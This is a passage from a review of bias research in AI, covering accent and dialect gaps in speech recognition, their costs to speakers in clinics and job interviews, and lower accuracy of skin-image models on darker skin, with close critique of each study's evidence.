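| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

Both models gave about 1.9 times as many wrong answers for Mandarin-accented voices as for American ones, a difference of 5.7 percentage points for one model and 4.8 for the other. These figures are not comparable with word error rates, because a model can mishear several words and still answer correctly.

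Synthetic voices let researchers compare accents on exactly the same texts, in the same styles, without differences in microphones or background noise. However, the text-to-speech system may render an accent in a way that no real speaker would. OpenAI's model had a slightly larger gap than Google's, so the gap is not simply a result of pairing Google's model with Google's voices, but a badly rendered accent could have made both models less accurate. The researchers compared their synthetic voices with real speech only in open models, whose internal representations they could examine, and found similar patterns. The size of the gap for real users of the two commercial assistants is therefore unknown.

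### Pronunciation and grammar

AAE is underrepresented in the text and speech that models learn from. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, November 2026) cites an estimate that AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open collections of training text. The study itself examines how much two features of AAE contribute to recognition errors.

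One feature of African American English (AAE) is consonant cluster reduction, in which a speaker drops the second of two consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tes" and "cold" like "col". Speakers of many other varieties of English do this too, especially when the next word begins with a consonant. Another feature is the null copula, in which a speaker omits "is" or "are", as in "she happy" or "they walking too fast". AAE speakers can omit the verb only in the present tense and only where standard English allows a contraction such as "she's", so "she was happy" keeps its verb.

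Mojarad and Tang took 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers from the AAE archive that Koenecke and colleagues had used. Some contained a word ending in a consonant cluster, some had a place where "is" or "are" could occur, and some had both, such as "they almost alike". They ran five open models on the utterances and compared the results for those with the AAE feature and those with the standard form. The last column of the table gives the odds that a model wrote a word correctly when the speaker pronounced the whole cluster, divided by the odds when the speaker reduced it.

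| Model | Overall WER | Points added by a missing "is" or "are" | Odds ratio for full clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, 250 hours of training data | 56.4% | 9.7 | 2.14 |
| Kaldi, 2,500 hours | 55.3% | 13.6 | 2.16 |
| wav2vec 2.0, base | 47.9% | 11.1 | 1.93 |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 42.1% | 13.0 | 1.56 |
| Whisper, smallest English version | 28.5% | 11.7 | 1.23 |

If a model gets half of the reduced words right, an odds ratio of 2.16 means it gets about 68% of the fully pronounced ones right. The effect was mostly limited to the reduced word itself. A reduced cluster raised the error rate of the whole utterance by at most about 3 percentage points, and the large wav2vec model was the only one that showed this increase in every analysis.

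A missing verb was much more harmful. This may be partly because a model inserts the verb it predicts. If someone says "she happy" and the model writes "she is happy", the insertion alone gives a WER of 1 / 2, or 50%. However, Mojarad and Tang did not check what the models wrote at these points, and utterances without the verb may also have contained other AAE features that they did not mark.

The researchers had suspected that the two features might compound, because an error on one word can deprive a model of the context it needs for the next. They compared two descriptions of the data, which differ only in the last term:

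WER = baseline + effect of reduced cluster + effect of missing verb + extra effect of both together

If a reduced cluster adds 2 points to the error rate and a missing verb adds 11, an utterance with both should have an error rate 13 points higher, provided the two don't interact. Including an interaction term did not significantly improve the fit for any of the five models, so the effects appear to add up. However, the estimates were not precise enough to exclude moderate interactions. Across the models, the combined effect could have been up to about 4 points larger or 8 points smaller than the sum.

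The large effect of a missing verb is compatible with the finding by Koenecke and colleagues that grammar did not explain the racial gap, if such grammatical features are rare. In their 2020 study, the average coded clip had 47 words, with 3.5 AAE features of pronunciation and only 0.5 of grammar. If a missing verb adds 12 points to the error rate but occurs in one utterance in 20, it adds only 0.6 points to the average. Mojarad and Tang included only utterances where at least one of their two features could occur, so they could not estimate how much either contributes to the overall gap.

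In the comparison of models, the larger wav2vec model and the Kaldi model with ten times as much training data made fewer errors overall, but a missing verb worsened their scores by more points than it did those of their smaller counterparts. The researchers did not test whether these differences were larger than chance would produce. All five models are old or small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how the best systems of 2026 handle AAE.

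The cluster results depend on software that judged from the sound whether a speaker had reduced a word. It agreed with one human annotator on 64% of words and with another on 41%, while the annotators agreed with each other on 60%. Such mistakes tend to make an effect look smaller. The archive's standard spelling also affects the scoring. A model that writes "tes" has transcribed the sound accurately but is still marked wrong, and the researchers noticed that the wav2vec models often did this.

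### Evidence from a single region

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2026) avoided one weakness of the 2020 study by comparing groups from the same region under the same recording conditions. It tested the 2022 versions of systems from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM on 16 speakers from Washington State: four Black, four white, four Mexican American and four Yakama, a Native American people. All of them read words from a list in the sentence "write ___ today".

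Averaged over the systems, the error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for Black speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers and 23% for Mexican American speakers. IBM's system had an error rate of 21% for both Black and white speakers but 35% for Mexican Americans, while Amazon's ranged only from 7% to 13%. Reading single words encourages careful speech, so the gaps may be larger in conversation.

The researchers looked for errors that matched known differences in pronunciation. Many Americans pronounce "caught" and "cot" alike, but when speakers kept the vowels distinct, the systems sometimes wrote "cot" for "caught". Other speakers pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike, and the systems confused those words. The systems also wrote "tess" for "test" and "neck" for "next".

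These examples show how an accent can lead to a specific wrong word, but the counts in Scott and colleagues' study are too small to support their claim that variation in pronunciation is the primary source of the gap. Only 13 of the 1,854 errors that Apple's system made for Black speakers coincided with any of the three features the researchers tabulated. White speakers reduced consonant clusters slightly more often than Black speakers and pronounced "caught" and "cot" differently almost as often, so these two features cannot explain much of the difference between the two groups. The numbers of Black and Yakama speakers also vary between the study's tables. The matched phrases from 2020 remain stronger evidence that sound contributes to the gap.

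### What misrecognition costs speakers

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, reported that recognition failures left African American users feeling "othered". In a larger study, *This Wasn't Made for Me* (June 2026), Liang and Wassink questioned 215 people in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson, most of them Black, Hispanic, Creole or Native American. When a device misunderstood them, 82.8% repeated themselves, and 49.8% said they had responded to failures by giving up on the technology. More than half (53.5%) reported feeling excluded because of their culture, ethnicity or race.

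Many also changed how they spoke. A participant from the Gulf Coast said, "I put on my white voice when I use it". Some blamed themselves even when they knew the system was at fault, and one person in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language". The researchers recruited participants through advertisements and community groups. They did not include speakers of mainstream American English, who also have to repeat themselves at times, so the percentages do not show how much greater the burden is for these communities.

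Such reactions could reinforce the loop described earlier, in which badly served users leave and their speech drops out of the training data. People who stay but put on another accent would contribute speech that sounds more like the majority's. Unwillingness to contribute does not seem to explain the shortage of dialect speech, since 75.5% of participants said they would provide voice samples to improve recognition of their dialect.

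## How speech recognisers produce fluent text from speech they misheard

Modern speech recognisers choose each word partly by what usually comes next in text, so they can turn misheard speech into a sentence that makes sense. Many recognition errors are of this kind. A reader who sees "cot" where "caught" belongs may suspect a mistake, but has no such clue when the wrong sentence makes sense.

### How a decoder chooses the next word

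An encoder first turns the recording into lists of numbers that represent the sound. A decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, a token being a short word or part of a longer one. At each step it calculates

P(next token | sound, tokens already written)

for every token in its vocabulary. In the simplest setting, it writes the most probable token, adds it to the text so far and repeats the calculation until the transcript is complete.

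The tokens already written matter because the decoder has learned from its training transcripts which words tend to follow others. Older recognisers kept this knowledge in a separate language model and combined its probabilities with those of the acoustic model. A modern decoder learns both together, but the older arithmetic shows how they interact. For a choice between "grow" and "go",

odds of "grow" over "go" = odds from the sound × odds from the earlier words

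Suppose that after "perhaps we should just", "go" is five times as likely as "grow":

| Recording | Odds from the sound | Odds from the earlier words | Combined odds | Word written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear to the model | 20 to 1 | 1 to 5 | 4 to 1 | "grow" (80%) |
| Unclear to the model | 2 to 1 | 1 to 5 | 2 to 5 | "go" (71%) |

In the second row, "grow" still fits the sound better, but the model writes "go". Background noise or a shortage of training data can weaken the evidence from the sound in this way. A model trained on few examples of an accent may have little basis for telling the two words apart, even in a clean recording, and so write the more common phrase.

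Something similar probably happened when Whisper-large-v3 transcribed "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". (Sea monkeys are brine shrimp sold as pets.) "Grow" and "go" differ by one consonant. "Sea" and "see" sound identical, so only context can distinguish them, and "go and see" is a stock phrase, although the speaker never said "and". After "go and see", "what happens" is a far more common ending than "monkeys", although the two sound nothing alike. Each error made the next more likely. This is a reconstruction, because Ginjala and colleagues, who published the example, do not give the model's probabilities at each step.

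Wav2Vec2-large, the oldest design tested, has no language model and turns sound directly into letters. Many of its errors are garbled phonetic spellings, which a reader can at least recognise as mistakes.

### Nine models compared

The example comes from their April 2026 comparison of nine models, which tested whether a stronger grasp of written language makes recognition less equal. Three of the models were versions of Whisper, whose decoder learned language from transcripts of speech. Five had a decoder built from a large language model (LLM), which had already learned from vast amounts of text. Most of that text is standard written English, so the concern was that these decoders would do worse on other varieties and widen the gaps between groups. The researchers ran all nine models on about 43,000 recordings from Common Voice and Fair-Speech. The Fair-Speech results were:

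| Model | Language model | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Black-to-white ratio | Highest-to-lowest ratio, all ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | None | 41.6% | 26.3% | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Whisper-small | Learned from transcripts | 18.6% | 10.5% | 1.77 | 4.04 |
| Whisper-medium | Learned from transcripts | 12.4% | 9.8% | 1.26 | 3.28 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Learned from transcripts | 10.2% | 9.4% | 1.09 | 3.13 |
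| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | LLM | 11.0% | 3.0% | 3.67 | 3.68 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | LLM | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | LLM | 11.7% | 4.9% | 2.38 | 3.47 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | LLM | 13.4% | 10.0% | 1.35 | 2.53 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | LLM | 12.1% | 7.6% | 1.60 | 2.28 |

Black speakers had the highest word error rate of the seven ethnic groups in every model. The difference from white speakers was statistically significant in all but Whisper-large-v3.

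Ginjala and colleagues conclude that LLM decoders do not amplify racial bias, based on the ratios in the last column, which run from 2.28 to 3.68 for the LLM decoders and from 3.13 to 4.04 for Whisper. This conclusion depends on the measure, because Asian speakers, not white speakers, had the lowest error rate in the Whisper models. Between Black and white speakers, all five LLM models had a larger gap than the two larger versions of Whisper, both as a ratio and in percentage points. Four of the five also made more errors for Black speakers than Whisper-large-v3 did. The models also had different training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the decoder. The results show no general widening of ethnic gaps, but they give little reassurance about the gap between Black and white speakers.

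### Invented words on Indian-accented speech

On 511 Common Voice recordings of Indian-accented English, Whisper's largest version inserted nearly one extra word for every ten spoken, a rate of 9.62%. Its rate was 0.96% on American accents and 0.52% on Canadian ones.

| Version of Whisper | WER, Indian accents | Words replaced | Words inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 17.6% | 12.9% | 3.2% |
| Medium | 13.2% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
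| Large-v3 | 19.0% | 8.3% | 9.6% |

Large-v3 replaced and omitted fewer words than the smaller versions, so it got more of the spoken words right. But it added so many words that its total error rate was higher than that of Whisper-small, which is about a sixth of its size. This ranking is uncertain. The 95% interval for large-v3's error rate runs from 9.5% to 43.5%, probably because a few recordings with very long insertions have a large effect on the total.

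Of the 495 inserted words, 43% belonged to loops, in which the decoder keeps repeating a phrase. When one speaker said "boyd was not always popular with rank and file officers", the model produced "the 1st day of" repeatedly. Each repetition makes another more probable, so a loop can sustain itself. Another 48% were small grammatical words. The remaining 9% were invented content, as in the sea monkeys example. Invented content is the hardest kind of insertion for a reader to notice.

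The five LLM-based models all inserted words at a rate of 3.1% or less on the same recordings. Ginjala and colleagues think how well these models handle accents depends mainly on how much they compress the sound before it reaches the decoder. Among three models of roughly 2 billion parameters, the ratio of the highest accent error rate to the lowest was 1.82 with the least compression, 2.00 with a medium amount and 3.30 with the most. Three models from three companies are weak evidence for this, and for ethnicity the model with the most compression had the smallest ratio.

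### Silence and damaged recordings

The researchers also damaged the recordings by adding noise, echo or silence, or by blanking out short stretches, each at three levels of severity. Heavy damage usually narrowed the relative gaps between groups by making everyone's results bad. With 30% of the sound blanked out, the ratio between ethnic groups' error rates fell in every model, but the word error rate of the most accurate one, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, rose from 4.7% to 33.9%. Under the same conditions, Whisper-small inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in repetitive loops, while the Qwen model inserted 1,353.

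Silence could instead widen the gaps between accents. When the researchers inserted a pause a quarter as long as the recording, the ratio between accents in Whisper-small's error rates rose from 3.2 to 15.0. The error rate for African accents more than quadrupled, while the rate for Canadian accents barely changed. But there were only 51 recordings of African accents, and longer pauses hardly raised the ratio, so a few repetition loops may explain the result.

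With the longest pauses, Whisper-large-v3's error rate rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for speakers from England and fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for speakers with Indian accents. A test on clean recordings may therefore not show which speakers will be misheard most often on a call with long pauses.

### Confidence scores for individual words

A recogniser's confidence in a word usually comes from the softmax probabilities of the tokens it wrote. Some developers instead train a second, smaller network to estimate confidence from the recogniser's internal numbers. Softmax probabilities can be misleading because "happens" could score highly after "go and see what" even if nobody said it. Words the recogniser leaves out get no score.

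Several speech recognition products give developers a confidence score for each word, and the developers decide whether to show it to users. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) obtained such scores from nine recognisers, including those of Amazon, Google and IBM, for *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*. Other systems return only text, as did four of the eight that Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2025) tested for *ASR Under the Stethoscope*.

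Kuhn and colleagues ran their nine recognisers on 90 three-minute English recordings and flagged every word whose confidence fell below a threshold. They chose the best threshold for each transcript after the fact, which a real user could not do. Even so, depending on the system, the flags caught only 36% to 64% of the wrong words, and only 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong. For Whisper, the figures were 54% and 48%. At those rates, a transcript with 80 wrong words would have about 90 flags, 43 on wrong words and 47 on correct ones, and 37 wrong words would have no flag.

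The average score for a whole transcript was more informative, because in all nine systems transcripts with lower average confidence tended to have more errors. An average might therefore help identify recordings that need a human transcriber, even if the individual flags are poor.

The flags did not help people correct transcripts either. Thirty-six German speakers edited Whisper transcripts while listening to the recordings. They reduced the word error rate by 47% with no words flagged, by 48% with a moderate number flagged and by 45% with many flagged. They had to work in real time and could not replay the sound, so the test does not show how well an editor without those limits could use the same flags.

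High confidence is even less reliable when there is noise. In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) added speech-like noise to recordings and saved Whisper-medium's confidence in each token. When the noise was roughly 3 to 63 times as powerful as the speech, 11.1% of all tokens were wrong but had a confidence above 0.7. The true figure could be higher, because the researchers first removed transcripts that were obviously invented.

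They then trained a small add-on to find overconfident tokens and lower their confidence scores. It cut the share of confident errors to 6.6% and the expected calibration error from 0.086 to 0.036. But the scores were hardly better at separating right tokens from wrong ones. At the threshold where accepting wrong tokens and rejecting right ones are equally common, the error rate fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%.

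Neither 2025 study reports results by accent, so they don't show whether confidence scores are worse at flagging errors for the speakers whom recognisers mishear most. They may be, since Kuhn and colleagues note earlier research suggesting that confidence scores become less reliable as transcripts become less accurate. To find out, researchers would need recordings from several accent groups, and would have to check how many errors the scores catch and how many correct words they flag in each group.

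### Transcripts of psychiatric interviews

Errors matter more when a transcript informs a decision about the speaker. Psychiatrists diagnose largely from what patients say, and hospitals are beginning to use speech recognition to document interviews. Kumar and colleagues tested eight systems on 162 recordings from an Indian psychiatric and neurological hospital, made on mobile phones in ordinary wards and consulting rooms. The results for four of the systems were:

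| System | WER, Indian English | WER, Hindi | WER, Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 18.5% | 35.0% |
| Sarvam | 34.3% | 39.0% | 54.4% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 46.8% | 71.7% | 98.6% |
| Google speech-to-text | 74.6% | 85.6% | 94.9% |

To compare speakers, the researchers used Sarvam, an Indian system that was the most accurate of those that timestamped each word. Its median WER was 56.75% for patients and 50.45% for doctors. Patients often gave short or broken answers and may have sat further from the phone, so accent and dialect are only two of the possible causes of the difference. There were 110 patients but only seven doctors, so a few doctors' voices could have shifted the result considerably.

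The error rate was also higher for patients without a degree than for graduates, at 43.2% against 37.6%. Much of this gap may come from language, because the graduates were concentrated in the English interviews, where error rates were lower for everyone. Within the English interviews, the error rate was slightly lower for patients without a degree.

The researchers suspect that Sarvam invented text, because it inserted so many words. Their breakdown of errors is hard to interpret, since the insertion rate they give for English (36.9%) exceeds the total error rate (34.3%). A transcript with a word error rate of 50% is unsafe as the only record of an interview, but they did not test whether the errors changed any diagnosis or treatment, so how often clinicians would be misled is unknown.

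### A complaint about a video interview

Job interviews can depend on transcripts too. In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed a *Complaint of Discrimination* on behalf of D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent. It accuses Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, and HireVue, which sells automated video interviews, of violating state and federal anti-discrimination law.

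According to the complaint, D.K. had worked at Intuit for five tax seasons, earned a bonus every year and helped lead a team of about 400 people. In 2024 she applied for promotion to seasonal manager, and Intuit asked her to record answers on HireVue's platform. She requested human captioning so that she could follow the spoken questions. Intuit told her that the platform had subtitles, but she found no way to turn them on and had to rely on her browser's automatic captions. Intuit rejected her in August. She later received feedback advising her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

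In its complaint, the ACLU describes how errors could accumulate. Speech recognition transcribes the applicant's answers, a language model interprets the transcript, and another model scores the applicant on job skills. If the transcript is wrong, the later models assess words the applicant never said. The ACLU cites research in which recognisers got about every other word wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. It also describes an earlier problem at Intuit, where software that checked whether employees followed a script marked D.K. down because it misrecognised her speech.

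The complaint argues that misrecognition was likely, but it includes no interview transcript or score to show that it happened. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers, that the complaint was "entirely without merit" and that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit also denied the allegations and said that it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If Friedman is right, no HireVue model scored D.K.'s answers and the allegation about transcripts fails, but the allegation about missing captions would remain.

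The ACLU filed the complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and no ruling or settlement is publicly known. In the 2026 newsletter *What's Up with AI and HR Tech Litigation?*, Bussing describes the case as still before an administrative agency, with little public information about its progress, and expects it to settle. In October, the ACLU filed another complaint in California, against the testing company Criteria (ACLU, 2026). That complaint is mainly about a test of emotional intelligence, but the ACLU also raises the concern that AI video interviews work less well for people with accents.

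## Skin images: accuracy on darker skin and the dispute over its cause

Koenecke and colleagues could separate pronunciation from wording because they had recordings of Black and white speakers saying the same phrases. Researchers who test skin models have no equally clean control, because the mix of diseases differs between light and dark skin. Most researchers attribute lower accuracy on dark skin to too few images of it in the training data. Some recent studies suggest that unfamiliar diseases matter more, but their evidence also has gaps.

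### What the public image collections contain

Developers train many skin models on images that anyone can download. *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (Wen, Khan and colleagues, 2021) found 21 open collections with 106,950 images in total. Most were dermoscopic images, taken through a lit magnifier held close to the skin. The collections gave the patient's Fitzpatrick skin type for only 2,436 images, of which ten showed type V and one type VI.

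Collections that record skin type may differ from those that don't, so these figures do not show how many images of dark skin exist in total. The collections' origins suggest there are few. Of the 14 that named a country, 11 came only from Europe, North America and Oceania, and none came from Africa. The labels had weaknesses too, as only 69% of the images labelled as cancer had a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample.

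Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, had annotators estimate the skin type in photographs from two online atlases. The resulting collection, Fitzpatrick 17k, covers 114 conditions:

| Skin type | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | 7,755 | 46.8% |
| III and IV | 6,089 | 36.7% |
| V and VI | 2,168 | 13.1% |
| Unclear | 565 | 3.4% |

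The collection has no images of type VI skin for 25 of the conditions. Types V and VI also make up a smaller share of the images of cancers (9.2%) than of the images of rashes and other conditions that are not growths (14.5%).

When the researchers trained a network on this collection, its accuracy was not consistently lower on the scarcer skin types. On a random fifth of the images, it named the right condition for 15.8% of type I images, 16.9% of type II, 28.9% of type V and 15.5% of type VI. A pattern appeared only when they trained on two neighbouring types and tested on the others. After training on types I and II, accuracy fell steadily from 15.9% on type III to 9.0% on type VI. After training on types V and VI, it fell from 12.9% on type IV to 4.4% on type I. Groh and colleagues take this as a sign that conditions look different on different skin types. That is plausible, but the mix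 of conditions also varies between skin types, which could explain some of the decline.

### How disease looks on darker skin, and how to measure skin tone

Doctors learn to recognise many inflammatory diseases by their redness, which annotators in the SkinCon audit marked far less often on dark skin. A camera whose colour balance suits lighter skin can make redness even harder to see. But some conditions are easier to see on dark skin. One example is tinea versicolor, a fungal infection that may change the colour of dark skin more noticeably, according to *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies of doctors and medical students.

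The Fitzpatrick scale, the usual way of grouping patients, is a poor guide to how dark their skin is. It is based on how skin reacts to sun, so people of quite different colouring can have the same type. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) used a questionnaire to assign Fitzpatrick types to 64 patients and measured the skin of 47 of them with a colorimeter, a device that records colour under controlled light. On an index of how much each scale's categories overlapped in measured colour, where lower is better, the Fitzpatrick scale scored 10.6 and the Monk scale, a set of ten colour swatches, scored 2.7. On another index, neither scale separated skin colours well.

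Estimating skin type from a picture adds more error. In the same study, people who labelled dermoscopic images through a phone app agreed with the type assigned in person 56% of the time, and only 36% of the time for type IV. The Fitzpatrick 17k annotators exactly matched a dermatologist's label for 25% to 59% of images, depending on the type, though they were usually within one step. Errors in group labels tend to make a gap between groups look smaller than it is.

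Some researchers calculate skin tone from the image itself, using the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180 / π

L is lightness, from 0 to 100, and b measures how yellow the colour is. Skin with L = 70 and b = 15 has an angle of 53°, which counts as light. With L = 40 and the same b, the angle is −34°, which counts as very dark. The calculation is precise, but its result depends on the lighting. Weir and colleagues found almost no agreement between angles from dermoscopic images and those from the colorimeter (scores of 0.00 to 0.19, where 1 is perfect).

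### The Diverse Dermatology Images study

Until 2022, no public collection for testing skin models contained biopsy-confirmed cancers on dark skin. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues created the first, known as DDI, from 656 photographs of lesions that doctors at Stanford had biopsied between 2010 and 2020 (*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, 2022). The models they tested are now old, but researchers still use the photographs.

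For each lesion on skin of type V or VI, the team looked for one on type I or II with the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and similar age. Where they found no exact match, they accepted a related diagnosis so that the proportion of cancers stayed the same. This gave them 207 images of dark skin, including 48 cancers, and 208 images of light skin, including 49. They did not match the remaining 241 images, which showed types III and IV.

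They tested three models. ModelDerm was trained on images of white and Asian patients, and DeepDerm on images of mostly white patients. The third was trained on HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images, also of mostly white patients. The main measure was AUC, used here to measure how well each model ranked cancers above benign lesions. Three dermatologists judged the same photographs.

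| | Light skin, all diseases | Dark skin, all diseases | Light skin, common diseases | Dark skin, common diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Dermatologists | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The models did badly here even on light skin, compared with their scores of 0.88 to 0.94 in earlier tests on more familiar images. The benign lesions were unusually hard to classify because a doctor had thought each one worth a biopsy. The HAM10000 model also had to classify clinic photographs, most of them taken with smartphones, after being trained only on dermoscopic images.

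The models did even worse on dark skin. ModelDerm detected 41% of cancers on light skin and 12% on dark skin, and DeepDerm detected 69% and 23%. The HAM10000 model classified nearly every lesion as benign in both groups. But ModelDerm and DeepDerm also correctly classified more benign lesions on dark skin (89% against 75% on light skin for ModelDerm, and 68% against 38% for DeepDerm). They classified fewer lesions of any kind as cancer when the skin was dark, which lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. The difference in sensitivity therefore exaggerates how much worse they were at telling cancers from benign lesions, and the AUC is a fairer measure.

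The matching was also looser than it sounds. Only 7 of the 49 cancers on light skin were uncommon ones, compared with 32 of the 48 on dark skin. From the published percentages, one can work out that DeepDerm detected 5 of the 16 common cancers on dark skin and 6 of the 32 uncommon ones. If uncommon cancers had been as rare on dark skin as they were on light skin, its sensitivity would have been

(42/49) × (5/16) + (7/49) × (6/32) = 29%

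instead of 23%. Since its sensitivity on light skin was 69%, this adjustment removes only about a seventh of the gap. For ModelDerm, the same calculation removes about a third. The AUC figures for common diseases are similarly mixed, with no gap for ModelDerm and a persistent one for the other two models. All of these comparisons rest on just 16 common cancers on dark skin.

Daneshjou and colleagues then trained DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model further on 60% of the photographs and tested them on another 20%, repeating this with 20 random splits. DeepDerm's AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM10000 model's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. Training on around 390 photographs was enough to close the gap, at least on images from the same clinics. This does not show what caused the gap, because the new photographs added both darker skin and uncommon diseases.

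Later studies have mostly found gaps in the same direction. A December 2025 meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, estimated that AUC is 0.07 lower on darker skin on average. It attributes the difference to imbalanced training data, but a pooled difference could equally come from a different mix of diseases.

### Tests of multimodal language models

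Multimodal language models accept pictures as well as text, so people can ask them for a diagnosis from a photograph. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) reports a test of SkinGPT-4, a dermatology model. Its diagnostic accuracy scores differed by 0.10 between the lightest and darkest skin, but only one dermatologist judged the answers.

In a larger test, *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) examined whether telling a model the patient's skin type would help. They gave the 656 DDI photographs to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and March 2026. They submitted each photograph four times, changing only the prompt: without a skin type, with the correct type, and with each of two wrong ones. The models listed their three most likely diagnoses, and a reviewer gave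 3 points if the correct one came first, 2 if second, 1 if third and 0 if it was missing.

Stating the correct skin type in the prompt made no significant difference. ChatGPT ranked the correct diagnosis first for 23.0% of the photographs without the skin type and 25.3% with it, and Gemini did so for 31.6% and 32.6%. Stating a badly wrong skin type may make the diagnoses somewhat worse. Out of 97 cases in which the prompt described light skin as dark or dark skin as light, the correct cancer disappeared from ChatGPT's list of diagnoses in 10 and appeared in 2. For Gemini, the numbers were 6 and 5. The researchers submitted each prompt only once, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between answers.

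Neither model was reliable on any skin type. When no skin type was stated, ChatGPT left the actual cancer off its list for 50% of the malignant lesions and Gemini for 32%. Both also listed at least one cancer for most of the benign lesions.

Their scores on cancers were much lower for the darkest skin. The table adds the number of common cancers in each group, from Daneshjou and colleagues:

| Skin type | Cancers | Common cancers | ChatGPT, average score | Gemini, average score |
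|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | 49 | 42 | 1.37 | 2.10 |
| III and IV | 74 | 65 | 1.45 | 2.09 |
| V and VI | 48 | 16 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The mix of cancers could explain most of this. If ChatGPT averaged 1.56 points on common cancers and 0.26 on uncommon ones, regardless of the patient's skin tone, its averages for the three groups would be 1.37, 1.40 and 0.69, almost exactly what the researchers measured. The mix cannot quite explain all of Gemini's drop. Even if Gemini averaged 2.45 on common cancers and zero on uncommon ones, its averages would be 2.10, 2.15 and 0.82, so part of the drop to 0.65 would remain.

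This arithmetic makes the gap poor evidence that skin tone had an effect until someone compares the models on the same cancers. It does not rule out an effect, because other combinations of scores would give the same averages. Bhagwat and colleagues leave it to future studies to identify which diagnoses produced the difference.

### Skin tone or unfamiliar disease?

In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (September 2026), Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues tried to measure the two effects separately. They used one model trained on skin cancers and other growths, two trained on a broad range of skin images and text (DermLIP and MONET), and one trained on ordinary photographs (DINOv3). They measured the effect of unfamiliar diseases with SCIN, a collection dominated by rashes, infections and other conditions absent from the cancer model's training data, and the effect of skin tone with DDI.

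They left the models unchanged and trained a simple classifier to sort images using the list of numbers with which each model internally represents an image. This made the test on SCIN fair to the cancer model, since the new classifier could learn the names of the new conditions. They measured balanced accuracy, the share of right answers averaged over categories, so that rare categories count as much as common ones.

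| Model | Skin growths | SCIN conditions | Gap between best and worst skin tone group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer model | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The cancer model's accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.21, close to the 0.14 expected from guessing among seven categories. The gaps between skin tone groups were smaller than this drop and did not consistently favor lighter or darker skin. The cancer model did worst on the lightest skin, and DINOv3 did worst on the darkest.

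Another test supports the finding about unfamiliar diseases. For each image, Kunwor and colleagues found the ten others that the model represented most similarly and counted how many had the same label. Among skin growths, the cancer model's share of matching neighbours was 0.42 above chance. Among the SCIN conditions, it was only 0.06 above chance, compared with 0.23 for DermLIP. Training on cancers alone seems to have produced a model that barely distinguishes between other skin conditions. DINOv3, which had no specific training in dermatology, distinguished them better.

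The evidence that skin tone matters little is much weaker. Each tone group had only 55 to 77 test images, of which perhaps 15 to 20 were cancers. The reported gap is the difference between the best and worst of three groups, so it cannot be negative, and small samples inflate it. With groups this small, the gap would typically be about 0.12 by chance even if true accuracy were identical. The measured gaps of 0.10 to 0.18 are compatible with no effect of skin tone, but also with a substantial one. Kunwor and colleagues describe DDI as holding the diagnosis "broadly fixed", but most of its cancers on dark skin are uncommon types, while most of those on light skin are common ones.

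The two effects are also on different scales. The classifier had eight categories to choose from for skin growths, seven for SCIN and two for DDI, where guessing already gives 0.5. One way to put them on a common scale is to compute

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

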